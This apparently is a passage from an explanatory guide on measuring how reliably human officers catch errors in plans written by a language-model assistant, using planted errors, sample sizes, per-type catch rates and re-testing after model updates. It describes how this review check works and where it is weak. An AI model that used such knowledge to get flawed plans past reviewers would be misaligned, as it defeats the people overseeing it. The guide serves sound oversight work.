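| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

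The 1% test is hard to pass even for an officer whose true miss rate is below 1%. An officer who misses 0.5% of errors has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. Before the test starts, an organisation should decide how many misses it will allow, because extending the test after each miss until the officer passes would weaken the guarantee.

Most organisations don't need a miss rate below 1% to justify review. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, review was worthwhile if the reviewer caught about 20% of the wrong ones. Ten planted errors can be enough to show that a reviewer does better than that. A reviewer who catches only 20% of errors would catch five or more out of ten about 3% of the time, so catching five is good evidence of a higher rate. The longer test is for cases where approval is the main protection against a disaster and somebody claims that it almost never fails.

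One officer who sees one planted error a day would need more than a year to reach 299. Thirty officers could reach it in ten working days, but the result would be a group average. If 29 of them caught every error and one missed half, the group would miss fewer than 2%, but the convoys handled by that one officer would still be poorly protected.

The errors also have to resemble the ones the assistant makes. An officer who catches 299 wrong digits hasn't shown that they can notice a missing constraint. The organisation can take examples from its own log, such as a 10% risk limit where the officer meant 2%, road data from last month, or a route that ignores the deadline. It should report a separate catch rate for each type. Showing a miss rate below 1% for each of three types takes about 900 errors in total.

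The test should also record the share of sound plans that officers reject, because rewarding officers only for catching flawed plans, or punishing them for missing flawed ones, would encourage them to object to everything.

Planting errors also affects the catch rate it is meant to measure. If one plan in a thousand contains a real error and the organisation plants an error in one of every 20, officers see about fifty times as many errors as they would without planting. They will probably pay closer attention as a result, so the measured catch rate may overstate how many errors they would catch without planting. The extra attention also protects against real errors, which is a reason to keep planting errors at a steady rate.

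The planted plan must never reach the convoy. Software should mark it in a record the officer can't see and keep anyone from carrying it out. As soon as the officer decides, the screen should reveal the test and show the real plan. The system shouldn't plant anything when time is short. An operator with 20 minutes to relieve an overloaded line can't spare five of them for a false plan, so tests of urgent decisions should be run in a simulator.

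A new version of the language model can make different mistakes, which officers may catch more or less often. Before switching, the organisation should therefore run the new version on logged requests and compare its plans with the old version's. If the new version makes different kinds of mistakes, the organisation needs to plant errors that match them and restart the count towards 299.
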